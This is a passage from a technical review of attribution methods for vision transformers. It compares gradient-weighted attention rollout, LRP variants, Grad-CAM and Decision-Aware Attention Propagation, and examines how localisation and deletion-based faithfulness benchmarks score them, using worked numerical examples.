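$$M^{(b)} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_h \big(\nabla A^{(b,h)} \odot A^{(b,h)}\big)^+, \qquad R \leftarrow R + M^{(b)} R$$

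Here $R$ is the accumulated map, which starts as the identity matrix. Since $R + MR = (I + M)R$, each update multiplies $R$ by $I + M$, which builds the same kind of product as before. This rule is much easier to implement than LRP because it needs only the attention matrices and their gradients, while LRP needs a custom implementation of every layer.

For the last block alone, the rule is the same as HiResCAM on the attention rows, with the ReLU applied to each head separately.

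On ViT-B, the two versions differed by less than 0.7 points on every masking test. The simpler rule did slightly better when masking started with the least relevant pixels and slightly worse when it started with the most relevant. Chefer and colleagues conclude that LRP is unnecessary here, which seems right for a plain classifier, at least on these tests.

### Two heads that disagree

An example with one block and two heads shows what the gradients add. The class token's attention weights on two patches are 0.8 and 0.2 in head 1, and 0.2 and 0.8 in head 2. For "cat", the gradient is +1 for both weights in head 1 and −1 for both in head 2. For "dog", the signs are reversed.

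Rollout averages the heads to (0.5, 0.5) for either class. The skip connection halves both numbers but leaves them equal. The simpler rule first multiplies by the gradients, which for "cat" gives (0.8, 0.2) from head 1 and (−0.2, −0.8) from head 2. The result then depends on when one removes the negative values:

| Method | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout, either class | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Cat", negatives removed before averaging | 0.4 | 0.1 |
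| "Cat", negatives removed after averaging | 0.3 | 0 |
| "Dog", negatives removed before averaging | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| "Dog", negatives removed after averaging | 0 | 0.3 |

Changing the class reverses the map whether negative values are removed before or after averaging across heads. The formula in Chefer's original paper leaves the order unclear because it puts the plus sign outside the average, but the later paper explains that both methods remove negatives first.

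This order raises the scores of patches on which the heads disagree. Patch 2 scores 0.1 for "cat" because head 1 contributes 0.2, even though head 2 contributes −0.8. If both heads gave each patch a weight of 0.5, their contributions would cancel, yet each patch would still score 0.25 for both "cat" and "dog".

The reversal depends on the sign of the gradient. GradSkip weights heads by the size of the gradients, so two classes with exactly opposite gradients would get identical head weights.

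### Why the values no longer add up to the score

In the example, patch 1 contributes $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ to the "cat" score and patch 2 contributes $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$, so the two heads together leave the score unchanged. The clipped map totals 0.5 in one version and 0.3 in the other, so neither version divides the heads' total contribution of zero among the patches. Chefer's LRP relevances add up to 1 at each layer, but they no longer do after the method multiplies them by gradients and removes the negatives.

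Multiplying across blocks takes the map further from the score. For two blocks,

$$\big(I + M^{(2)}\big)\big(I + M^{(1)}\big) = I + M^{(2)} + M^{(1)} + M^{(2)}M^{(1)}$$

The last term contains the gradient of the class score twice. Doubling the weights of the final linear head doubles every class score and leaves their order unchanged, but it also doubles $M^{(1)}$ and $M^{(2)}$ and quadruples their product. This can change the ranking of the patches.

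Suppose $M^{(2)}$ gives the class token 0.4 from patch 1 and 0.1 from patch 2, and the only nonzero entry of $M^{(1)}$ gives patch 1 0.5 from patch 2. Patch 1 then scores 0.4 and patch 2 scores $0.1 + 0.4 \cdot 0.5 = 0.3$. Doubling both matrices raises the scores to 0.8 for patch 1 and $0.2 + 0.8 \cdot 1 = 1.0$ for patch 2. The network still predicts the same class, but patch 2 now ranks above patch 1.

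This may be rare in practice. Chefer and colleagues mention that the gradients typically make the accumulated values small. When the values are small, the product terms nearly vanish, and the map is close to a plain sum of the class token's rows over all blocks. Attention between patches then hardly affects the map, although tracing that attention was the original reason for multiplying the matrices.

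The class token's own entry also has to be dropped because of the identity matrices. Each factor has at least 1 on its diagonal and no negative entries, so the class token's own entry in $C$ is at least 1 and could easily exceed all the patch scores. Without that entry, the map can still rank patches, but it can't support a statement such as "this patch accounts for 12% of the boat score", which pure LRP is meant to provide.

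### Where the gain comes from

Chefer and colleagues removed parts of their method in turn and measured the map's overlap with the object (mIoU) and the area under the accuracy curve during masking, all on ViT-B:

| Variant | mIoU (higher is better) | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 61.95 | 17.03 | 54.16 |
| Attention weights in place of gradients | 59.88 | 18.23 | 52.88 |
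| Last block only | 59.93 | 18.01 | 52.43 |
| One block near the input only | 39.06 | 27.33 | 37.42 |

Using all 12 blocks instead of just the last adds only about 2 points of overlap. Weighting the last block's attention by gradients and relevance adds more than 13 points over its raw attention, which scores 46.37 on the same test. Chefer and colleagues therefore attribute most of their advantage to this weighting and less to the product across blocks. The weighted last block alone also beats full rollout, which uses all 12 blocks and scores 55.42.

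It is harder to tell whether the gradients or the relevance contribute more. Partial LRP, a baseline that shows the LRP relevance of the last attention matrix without any gradients, already reaches an overlap score of 57.94, which suggests that relevance accounts for most of the result. But the later paper keeps the gradients, drops the relevance and does almost as well on the masking tests. Most likely, either signal can identify the useful heads, and adding the other helps little. These results come from different tests, however, since the later paper reports no overlap scores for ViT-B.

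Gradients make the map depend on the class, but they add only about 2 points of overlap. Most ImageNet photographs show a single main object, so a map can cover that object without distinguishing between classes.

### Why positive-only relevance ignores the class

LRP's maps are often not class-specific, even though LRP starts from a chosen class score. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, used LRP's positive-only rule to explain the top three predictions of three convolutional networks and a random set of classes. For any given image, the maps for different classes were almost identical.

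*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) traces this to the mathematics of the rule. Positive-only LRP divides each output's relevance into non-negative shares, so propagating it through the network means multiplying non-negative matrices. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix, whose columns are all multiples of one vector. The result then has the same pattern whatever relevance enters at the top, and differs only in scale, which rescaling the map removes. Rollout's rows become similar for the same reason.

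Suppose every layer has two inputs and two outputs, and each output passes 0.7 of its relevance to the input below it and 0.3 to the other. "Cat" starts as (1, 0) and "dog" as (0, 1):

| Layers passed | "Cat" | "Dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.42, 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.505, 0.495 | 0.495, 0.505 |

If the shares were 1.5 and −0.5 instead, they would still add up to 1, but the difference between the classes would double at every layer. Negative shares thus keep the classes apart, but the values may become very large. Sixt and colleagues observed a similar trade-off in the αβ-rule. The rule still converged with the common setting α = 2, β = 1. Much higher settings could avoid convergence but gave noisy maps.

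Another test compared maps for the true class with maps for a random class on 200 ImageNet images, using a similarity index that equals 1 for identical pictures. Methods that converge scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. Neither the proportional LRP rule, which keeps negative shares, nor plain gradients converged.

Sixt and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, but Chefer's LRP baselines show the same behaviour on ViT-B. Partial LRP's masking scores for the predicted class and the true class were identical to two decimals. This is surprising because at most four weight matrices lie between the class score and the last block's attention, but dense layers can converge quickly. In a six-layer network, Sixt and colleagues found that positive-only LRP made random starting vectors almost perfectly parallel.

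If the relevance in Chefer's method is similarly insensitive to the class, most of the difference between its maps for different classes must come from the gradients. $C$ is also a product of non-negative matrices, so its rows may converge too. But the class affects every matrix in that product, whereas in LRP it affects only the starting vector, so $C$ can still depend on the class even if its rows converge.

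A class-insensitive map can still be useful. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a theory of why rules that filter out negative values highlight regions whose removal matters, even though randomising the network's weights barely changes the maps. Sixt and colleagues similarly concede that such maps may be useful for medical scans, where local features may predict a disease and nothing in the image points to a competing class.

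### Subtracting the other classes

Gu and colleagues' remedy is to compute a second map for the opposite of the class and subtract it:

$$R_{\text{CLRP}} = \max\big(0,\; R - R_{\text{dual}}\big)$$

$R_{\text{dual}}$ is computed either by spreading the same score evenly over all other classes or by reversing the signs of the class's weights in the last layer. Subtracting it from the class's original map removes what the two maps share and leaves the relevance specific to that class.

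Sixt and colleagues object that subtraction does not undo the convergence. After five layers in the example, "cat" minus "dog" is (0.01, −0.01), which becomes (0.01, 0) after clipping the negative value to zero. Rescaling turns this into (1, 0), a map that looks decisive but is based on 1% of the relevance. In a real network, subtraction can recover coarse differences between classes, but not detail that the earlier steps removed. It also does not conserve relevance. Both maps start from the same score, so if each conserves relevance, their difference sums to zero before clipping and to an arbitrary positive number afterwards.

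For methods based on gradients, one can build the contrast into the starting point by explaining the probability $p_c$ after the softmax, as CLIP-ES does, instead of the raw score $y^c$:

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c\Big(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial x} - \sum_j p_j \frac{\partial y^j}{\partial x}\Big)$$

The bracket subtracts the average gradient of all classes, weighted by their probabilities, so evidence that supports every likely class equally cancels. On a photograph of a husky, the map would therefore emphasise what separates a husky from a malamute and might leave out much of the dog. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) re-implemented this approach and extended it to vision transformers with good results, though some methods needed small changes such as removing a ReLU.

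### Testing for class-specificity

Chefer and colleagues tested for class-specificity by running the masking experiment twice, with maps for the predicted class and with maps for the true class. When masking started with the most relevant pixels, the area under the accuracy curve changed as follows (lower is better):

| Method | Predicted class | True class |
|---|---|---|
| Chefer's method | 17.03 | 16.04 |
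| Grad-CAM on attention rows | 34.06 | 33.56 |
| Partial LRP | 19.64 | 19.64 |

When the network classifies an image correctly, the predicted and true classes are the same, so the whole difference comes from misclassified images. If the network got one image in five wrong, an average change of 1 point would mean a change of about 5 points on those images. When the map is for the predicted class, the test removes evidence for the wrong answer on these images, which can lead the network to the right one and raise its accuracy. When the map is for the true class, the test removes evidence for the right answer, so a class-specific method should score lower in the second column, as Chefer's method and Grad-CAM do.

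The size of the fall is less informative because it depends on how well a map ranks pixels as well as on how much the map changes. Grad-CAM's smaller fall therefore doesn't mean it is less class-specific. Chefer and colleagues also showed images containing two objects, and only their method and Grad-CAM produced clearly different maps for the two classes.

Some benchmarks even give higher scores to maps that are insensitive to the class. In Chefer's text experiments, annotators marked whole sentences as the reason for a film review's rating. Partial LRP highlighted both positive and negative words in those sentences, which matched the annotations better than highlighting only the words that supported one class.

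### Decision-Aware Attention Propagation

Jo, Jang and Park (2026), in *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*, take the class information from Grad-CAM and insert it into rollout. They rescale the Grad-CAM scores of the patches to run from 0 to 1, which gives each token $j$ a prior $d_j$, with 1 for the class token. In each block, with $\tilde A$ as the head-averaged attention plus the identity, the method computes

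$$\hat T_{ij} = \tilde A_{ij}\, d_i\, d_j, \qquad T_{ij} = \frac{\hat T_{ij}}{\sum_k \hat T_{ik}}$$

and multiplies the matrices $T$ across blocks. The factor $d_i$ is the same throughout row $i$, so it cancels in the division, as Jo and colleagues point out. What remains is ordinary rollout in which the prior scales down attention to patches that Grad-CAM considers unimportant.

In the example with two heads, Grad-CAM on the attention rows gives (0.6, −0.6) for "cat". After the ReLU and rescaling, the priors are 1 and 0. Applying these priors changes the class token's row in $\tilde A$ from (1, 0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0.5, 0), which normalises to (0.67, 0.33, 0). For "dog", the normalised row is (0.67, 0, 0.33). The patch with the lowest Grad-CAM score always has a prior of 0, so it disappears from the map however much attention it received.

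Jo and colleagues measured class sensitivity on 800 ImageNet training images by comparing the map of the predicted class with that of the runner-up. They print the formula $1 - \rho/2$, where $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the two maps. Identical maps would then score 0.5, yet rollout scores 0.000, so the intended formula must be $(1-\rho)/2$. On that reading, their results for ViT-B with classes sampled equally are:

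| Method | Class sensitivity | Implied rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.000 | 1.00 |
| GMAR | 0.000 | 1.00 |
| Chefer's method | 0.027 | 0.95 |
| Rollout, with the Grad-CAM prior applied only at the end | 0.252 | 0.50 |
| Decision-Aware Attention Propagation | 0.259 | 0.48 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.262 | 0.48 |

*GMAR* (2025), an earlier method by the same three researchers, uses gradients to weight whole heads before rollout. Its score shows that adding gradients to rollout is not enough to make the map class-specific.

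The two tests measure different things, so the low score of Chefer's method does not necessarily contradict the claim that it is class-specific by design. The runner-up is often closely related to the predicted class, such as another breed of dog, and accurate maps for two breeds may well be similar. Rank correlation also counts all 196 patches equally, so a map's brightest spot can move while most of its ranking stays the same. A higher score is not always better, since two unrelated random maps would score about 0.5, more than any method in the table.

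The ablation shows that the class-specificity comes mainly from the Grad-CAM prior itself, not from inserting it into every block. Multiplying the finished map from ordinary rollout by the prior scores 0.252, and inserting the prior into every block raises the score only to 0.259. The network's confidence when it sees only the top 10% of patches also hardly changes, at 62.9% and 63.3% of the original.

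Jo and colleagues nevertheless argue for inserting the prior into every block, because the intermediate layers' maps then resemble the final map more closely. In the ablation, the correlation between intermediate and final maps rises from −0.134 to 0.865, although their main comparison gives 0.103 for the same method on the same model. Some increase is expected anyway, since every block uses the same prior. The method's sensitivity to the class thus comes almost entirely from Grad-CAM, which requires choosing a feature map, and the description of the prior doesn't specify which one to use.

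## Localisation: does the map fall on the object?

A localisation test compares a map with a box or outline that marks the object in a photograph. The tests differ in how much of the map they use, so a map can do well on one and fail another.

### Three ways to score a map

The Pointing Game checks only whether the map's highest-scoring pixel lies in the object's region, often a bounding box (the smallest upright rectangle around the object). The score is the share of images where it does. The expected score for randomly chosen pixels is the average share of the image that the region covers.

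The energy-based Pointing Game uses the whole map. With non-negative scores $L_i$, it measures the share of the total that falls on the object:

$$\text{EBPG} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{object}} L_i}{\sum_i L_i}$$

A uniform map scores the object's own share of the area.

Segmentation overlap first turns the map into a yes-or-no mask by marking every score above a threshold. Intersection over union (IoU) then divides the area that the mask and the object share by the area that either of them covers. If the object fills a fraction $a$ of the image and the map marks a fraction $p$ at random, the expected IoU is about

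$$\frac{ap}{a + p - ap}$$

Mean IoU (mIoU) is usually the average of the object's IoU and the background's IoU. This raises the chance level, because the background is often the larger region.

Suppose an image has 16 patches, and the object covers four of them inside a bounding box of six. Map A gives 5 to one object patch, 1 to the other three and to four background patches, and 0 to the rest. Map B is nearly flat. It gives 1.05 to one background patch outside the box, 1.01 to each object patch and 1.00 to the remaining eleven. With the threshold at each map's own mean, the scores are:

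| Test | Map A | Map B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing Game (box) | Hit | Miss | 0.38 |
| Energy on the object | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| IoU with the object | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 for A, 0.16 for B |

Map B overlaps the object better because thresholding ignores how far a score exceeds the threshold. But its highest score is on the background, and it has no more energy on the object than a uniform map would.

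### Chefer's segmentation test

When Chefer's group introduced their method, they compared it with five others on ViT-B/16. Chefer and colleagues used ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of 4,276 photographs from 445 categories with outlined objects. For pixel accuracy, the share of pixels that a mask classifies correctly, they cut each map at its mean. They also reported mean average precision (mAP), which works on the unthresholded scores. Higher is better throughout:

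| Method | Pixel accuracy | mAP | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer's method | 79.70 | 86.03 | 61.95 |
| Partial LRP | 76.31 | 84.67 | 57.94 |
| Attention rollout | 73.54 | 84.76 | 55.42 |
| Raw attention, last block | 67.84 | 80.24 | 46.37 |
| Grad-CAM on attention rows | 64.44 | 71.60 | 40.82 |
| Plain LRP | 51.09 | 55.68 | 32.89 |

Chefer's method leads on all three measures, but its lead over rollout is 6.5 points in mIoU and only 1.3 points in mAP. The two methods therefore rank pixels almost equally well, and much of the difference in mIoU probably comes from where the threshold falls.

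Plain LRP may localise objects no better than chance. A random map that marks half of the pixels has a pixel accuracy of 50%, whatever the size of the object. Its mIoU is about 33% if the object fills a third of the image and the average counts object and background equally. This is only a rough comparison, because Chefer and colleagues do not report chance levels and a threshold at the mean may not mark exactly half of the pixels. The result is also weak evidence about LRP today, since this baseline used the old rules, without even Chefer's own normalisation for products and skip connections.

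Three methods in the table (raw attention, partial LRP and Grad-CAM) use only the last block's attention to make their maps. Partial LRP scores more than 11 points of mIoU above raw attention, while Grad-CAM scores more than 5 points below it, so weighting the heads by their averaged gradients was worse than not weighting them at all. This counts against that adaptation of Grad-CAM but not against gradients in general, since Chefer's method also uses them and does much better, even when restricted to the last block.

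AttnLRP did not exist yet. Bakish and colleagues later used it as the baseline in a segmentation test, but they tested DeiT models, so their results can't be used to rank AttnLRP against the methods in the table.

### A benchmark of thirteen methods

Nishankar and colleagues compared more methods under one protocol: six gradient methods, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, attention rollout and AttnLRP, and three methods that hide parts of the image and observe the output. They tested eight pretrained networks. Among these, only ViT-B/16 has a global class token, and they applied rollout and AttnLRP only to that network. Every method explained the network's predicted class on the same 1,000 validation images from ImageNet-S, which adds pixel-level object masks to ImageNet photographs.

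Before scoring the maps, they took the absolute value of each one and rescaled it from 0 to 1. They computed all metrics with Quantus, an open-source toolkit for evaluating explanations. Besides localisation, they measured faithfulness, stability, concentration and computing time.

The Pointing Game used a bounding box around each mask, and the energy-based version used the mask itself. They applied the energy-based test only to gradient methods and the two Grad-CAM variants, so AttnLRP and rollout have no score on it. Some of the results for ViT-B/16 are:

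| Method | Pointing Game (box) | Energy on the object (mask) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| LIME | 0.87 | |
| SmoothGrad | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | |
| Attention rollout | 0.64 | |
| Gradient × Input | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Chance | 0.61 | 0.18 |

LIME hides groups of neighbouring pixels and fits a simple linear model to the network's responses. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. The resulting map reflects how sensitive the network's score is to each pixel and does not divide that score into contributions. SmoothGrad still localises objects about as well as AttnLRP, so a good localisation result can't show that a map's values are contributions.

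The Pointing Game does little to distinguish between good methods because the average box covers 59% of the image and random points hit it 61% of the time. The average mask covers only 18% of the image, so roughly 70% of a typical box is background, and a point can count as a hit without landing on the object.

Scoring against the masks instead of the boxes makes the test harder. Grad-CAM puts 56% of its energy on the object, about three times the share of a uniform map. Nishankar and colleagues conclude from all eight networks that Grad-CAM's apparent dominance is largely an artefact of the boxes. On ViT-B/16, however, it still leads the six scored methods by a wide margin.

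The highest pixel in a Grad-CAM++ map falls inside the box less often than a random point does, but 44% of the map's energy falls on the object, more than for any of the gradient methods. An unstable weighting could cause this by creating a few extreme values in the wrong place.

The gap between Grad-CAM and AttnLRP is less certain than it appears in the table. The benchmark's significance tests required results from all eight networks, so they excluded AttnLRP and rollout. In HiLRP, a later paper with the same first author, Nishankar and colleagues give AttnLRP a Pointing Game score of 0.78 on ViT-B instead of 0.83. They tested that paper's full grid of methods on 100 images, which gives such a score a standard error of about 0.04, so sampling alone could explain the difference. The HiLRP method scored only 0.70. Eleven of the benchmark's 13 methods have the same ViT-B score in both papers,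 to two decimals, so the later paper probably reused those results rather than confirming them independently.

The benchmark normalised the image colours in the same way for all eight networks. The HiLRP paper warns that this can severely lower the accuracy of a network trained with different normalisation values and make its maps invalid. Whether it affected ViT-B/16 depends on which pretrained version the benchmark used.

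### A map that never sees the image

A random point is a weak baseline because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. For HiLRP, Nishankar and colleagues added as a control a Gaussian blob at the centre of the picture, identical for every image and computed without the network. On ImageNet-S, the blob came close to a perfect score in the Pointing Game and had the highest average precision and IoU of everything they tested, including the real attribution methods.

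On these images, the 0.93 reported above is far better than the score of a random point, but it may be no better than pointing at the centre every time. The floor of 0.18 for the energy-based test has the same weakness because it is the score of a uniform map. A central blob would put more of its energy on a central object, but the benchmark does not report how much more.

Nishankar and colleagues recommend reporting such a control alongside localisation scores. In their tests, only one measure distinguished real maps from the blob: the share of relevance inside the object, compared with that of a uniform map. They computed it with boxes instead of masks and acknowledge that photographs with several objects, or with objects away from the centre, would be a better test. ImageNet-Segmentation also consists of ImageNet photographs, so the same control would be useful for Chefer's results.

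### Why Grad-CAM's rank changed

Grad-CAM was second to last in Chefer's test, 15 points behind rollout, but first in the later benchmark, where rollout was close to chance. Both groups used ViT-B/16 and ImageNet photographs but measured different things.

Chefer's test used attention rows as the feature maps, while the benchmark used normalised tokens. The token version can mark every patch that resembles the object, which helps the map land on it.

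The two studies also compare different methods, with only Grad-CAM and rollout appearing in both. The benchmark omits Chefer's method and partial LRP, the top two methods in the first test, while the first test omits AttnLRP, LIME and SmoothGrad. Grad-CAM's rise to first place in the benchmark therefore does not mean that it outperformed Chefer's method.

The choice of metric alone can cause Rollout's fall. Its maps on ViT-B/16 are nearly flat, with scattered energy on background tokens. Map B in the worked example is similar. It gets an IoU of 0.80 because the object patches are slightly above average, but it misses in the Pointing Game because its brightest patch is off the object. A compact Grad-CAM map can do the opposite if its peak falls on the object but the map covers only part of it.

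The two results are therefore compatible. Measuring how much each difference contributes would require running rollout, Chefer's method and both versions of Grad-CAM on the same images and scoring them with both metrics.

### Absolute values and signed maps

Nishankar and colleagues normalised all maps in the same way to keep differences in scale from affecting the comparison. The normalisation takes absolute values, which leaves Grad-CAM maps unchanged because they contain no negative values after the ReLU. In an AttnLRP map, however, a negative value is evidence against the class, and taking its absolute value gives it the same weight as equally strong evidence for the class.

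Suppose an image has two object patches and two background patches. The table below compares keeping only the positive relevance with taking absolute values, leaving out the rescaling:

| Relevance on the object | Relevance on the background | Positive part only | Absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2 | −4, 1 | 0.83 of the energy on the object, peak on the object | 0.50, peak on the background |
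| 3, −4 | 2, 1 | 0.50, peak on the object | 0.70, peak on the object |

In the first row, the LRP map correctly marks something in the background as evidence against the class, and taking absolute values turns this into a localisation error. In the second row, the evidence against the class is in the object itself, perhaps because it resembles another breed of dog, and taking absolute values improves the score. Taking absolute values can therefore raise or lower LRP's score, and the benchmark has no run with signed maps to show which happened.

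Absolute values also prevent cancellation. If two neighbouring pixels in a patch have relevance 60 and −59, they add up to 1, but their absolute values add up to 119. The brightest part of the map may then be where large contributions cancelled, not where the total contribution was largest. Summing the relevance in each patch before taking absolute values would avoid this and put AttnLRP on the same 14 by 14 grid as Grad-CAM. The Pointing Game uses a single pixel, so a noisy pixel-level map is at a disadvantage to a smooth one.

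Rescaling each map to between 0 and 1 can itself change the energy on the object, because it subtracts the map's lowest value. For Map B, this raises the energy from 0.25 to 0.44 without changing the ranking of the patches. The effect would be largest for nearly flat maps, such as those from rollout.

### Stable maps can be empty

Localisation scores do not show whether a map stays the same when the image barely changes. Nishankar and colleagues tested this with Max-Sensitivity (lower is more stable). They also measured how concentrated each map was, with a coefficient that is 0 for a flat map and approaches 1 when a few pixels hold nearly everything. On ViT-B/16, the results include:

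| Method | Max-Sensitivity | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.090 | 0.126 |
| RISE | 0.186 | 0.023 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.699 | 0.406 |
| AttnLRP | 0.926 | 0.692 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.939 | 0.706 |

RISE applies many random masks to the image and averages the masks, weighting each by the class score of the masked image. Rollout is ten times as stable as AttnLRP, but the three most stable of the 13 methods also have the flattest maps, and a nearly flat map has few features that a small change could move. Rollout also ignores the class score, so it responds to changes in the evidence for a class only if they alter the attention weights.

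The Gaussian blob would have a Max-Sensitivity of 0 because it is the same for every image. It would be the most stable method and nearly perfect in the Pointing Game, yet contain no information about the network. An unstable map can still be accurate, because if a small perturbation changes which evidence the network uses, the map has to change too. A fairer test would compare the change in the map with the change in the network's computation.

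AttnLRP's score is more informative than rollout's because its maps are about as concentrated as Grad-CAM's. But its advantage over Grad-CAM is doubtful because Grad-CAM's mean was only 0.27 in the smaller run, which used a different implementation.

### Birds with known parts

None of these tests checks whether the network used the region that a map marks. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) built the *FunnyBirds* dataset to check this. It contains 50,500 computer-generated pictures of 50 invented bird species. Every bird has the same neutral body, and its species depends only on the combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The backgrounds, lighting and viewpoint vary at random.

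A program draws the birds, so it can redraw any picture with one part left out. The resulting drop in the class score measures how much the network relied on that part. Hesse and colleagues included birds with missing parts in training, so the redrawn pictures are similar to ones the network was trained on. Removing parts from a photograph would produce pictures unlike anything in the training data.

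One of their tests adds up a map's scores within each part and compares the order of the parts with the order of the measured effects. It converts the rank correlation $\rho$ to a score of $(1+\rho)/2$, so a perfect order gets 1 and an unrelated order averages 0.5. Suppose the effects and two maps are as follows:

| | Beak | Tail | Wings | Eyes | Feet | Total on the bird | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
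| Fall in class score | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | | |
| Map 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Map 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 10 | 0.1 |

Both maps have the same amount of energy on the bird and peak there, so they score the same on the Pointing Game and its energy-based form. A perfect outline of the whole bird would also include the body, which is identical in all 50 species and so cannot help distinguish between them.

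Other tests check whether a map marks enough parts to identify the species, whether it leaves out parts that make no difference, and whether it shifts to the right parts when it is computed for another species. Hesse and colleagues combined the results into one score for each of 24 pairings of a method and a network.

Chefer's method on ViT-B/16 had the second-highest score of the 24, and rollout also did well, although it cannot distinguish between species. Grad-CAM seemed to work better on convolutional networks. Hesse and colleagues cite Chefer's paper for Grad-CAM, so they may have used the version based on attention rows. For these three methods, the results agree with those of Chefer's segmentation test. This offers only limited support for the idea that localisation follows what the network used, because Hesse and colleagues did not score overlap with the bird, and their combined score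 covers much more than location.

Their results for individual properties are less encouraging. The methods tended to find the important areas, but every method they examined was weak at ranking the parts by importance. Coarse methods such as Grad-CAM also tended to miss relevant parts, perhaps because the parts are small. A test that only checks whether a map falls on the object would detect neither problem.

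Hesse and colleagues also compared Integrated Gradients with and without absolute values. This method multiplies each pixel by its average gradient along a path from a reference image. Taking absolute values slightly improved how completely the maps covered the relevant parts, but made them worse at telling species apart and slightly lowered the overall score. Hesse and colleagues suspect that negative values help identify regions that do not belong to the class. The same might hold for LRP, although they did not test signed and absolute versions of it.

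Removing one part at a time assumes that the network treats the parts separately. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a species, removing just one of them may barely change the score, and both will seem unimportant. Hesse and colleagues accept this simplification. In a separate test, a map gets credit for marking any set of parts that is enough to identify the species. They also concede that artificial birds do not pose all the difficulties of real photographs.

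### When the background is evidence

In FunnyBirds, the background is unrelated to the species, so a good classifier should ignore it. In photographs, a classifier that only has to name the object may rightly rely on the background, such as the water around a boat. A method that always outlined the boat would then get a better localisation score than one that correctly marked the water, even though its map would misrepresent what the classifier used.

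Nishankar and colleagues treat the 44% of Grad-CAM's energy that falls off the object as a failure to localise. Some of it surely is, given the coarse grid and the averaged gradients. But if the network takes a fifth of its evidence from the surroundings, a perfect map would score 0.80 rather than 1.00. Nobody has measured how much of the network's evidence comes from the object in these images, so we can't tell how far Grad-CAM's 0.56 is from the best possible score.

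A wrong prediction causes a similar problem, because the benchmark compares a map for the predicted class with a mask of the labelled object. If a picture of a dog on a sofa is labelled "dog" and the network predicts "sofa", a map that marks the sofa is correct but scores as a miss. The HiLRP paper notes that errors on ImageNet-S are mostly confusions between two classes that could both fit the same object, so this probably affects few images.

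Localisation remains useful when the task requires the object's position, as in segmentation, or when one already knows that the network relies on the object. Hesse and colleagues check this reliance directly by removing background objects one at a time and counting those that lower the class score by less than 5%. The same check cannot be done on a photograph, because nobody knows what the camera would have recorded if part of the background, such as water, had not been there.

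## Faithfulness: does removing the marked patches change the prediction?

Removal tests remove parts of the image in the order a map ranks them and measure how the network's output changes. They don't require the object's location, so a map that marks the water around a boat can do well if the network relies on the water.

### Two curves under four names

Deletion removes patches or pixels from the whole image, starting with the highest-scoring ones. The network runs again after each step, and its confidence in the class, or its accuracy over many images, is plotted as a curve. If the map marks the evidence the network uses, the curve drops early, so a smaller area under it is better. Chefer and colleagues call this positive perturbation. Their negative perturbation removes the lowest-scoring parts first, so the curve should stay high and a larger area is better. Insertion starts with an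 empty image and restores the highest-scoring parts first, and a larger area is again better.

Suppose an image has four patches, which a map ranks A, B, C, D, and the network's confidence changes as follows:

| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| Least relevant first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.70 |

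The table has no separate row for insertion because its area is the same as for negative perturbation, 0.70. Restoring A, then B, then C produces the same partial images as removing D, then C, then B, but in the opposite order. The two tests give different results only if they fill the removed patches differently or track different outputs.

A random ranking has the same expected area in both directions, so the difference between the two areas averages zero. In the example, the difference is 0.375. The difference is more informative than either area alone because each area also depends on how quickly the network fails when it loses any part of the image.

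### What fills the gap

A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, so a tester has to replace a removed patch with something, usually black, grey, noise or a blur. When Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out parts of a flatworm photograph in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, a ResNet-50 classified it as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on the pattern of the missing parts. Across ImageNet, its predictions shifted towards a few such classes. Once a quarter of the image was black, they were largely unrelated to the original content. The ResNet's predictions also changed quickly when the least relevant patches were removed first, so a falling curve did not prove that the map had identified the relevant patches.

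A vision transformer processes a set of tokens, and one can simply leave some out. The equivalent in code is attention masking, which sets the query-key product of every removed token to a large negative number before the softmax, in every layer. With $m_i = 0$ for removed tokens and 1 for the rest, the attention weights become

$$a_i = \frac{m_i\, e^{s_i}}{\sum_j m_j\, e^{s_j}}$$

and the remaining tokens share all of the attention.

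The method used to remove a patch can reverse the result of a test. In the earlier example of an attention head, setting the value of patch 1 to zero lowered the output from 2.5 to 1, while hiding the patch from the attention raised it to 4. Covering a patch with a grey square may act like setting its value to zero, while dropping its token hides it from the attention. The choice of method therefore affects how the frozen-attention rule and AttnLRP compare.

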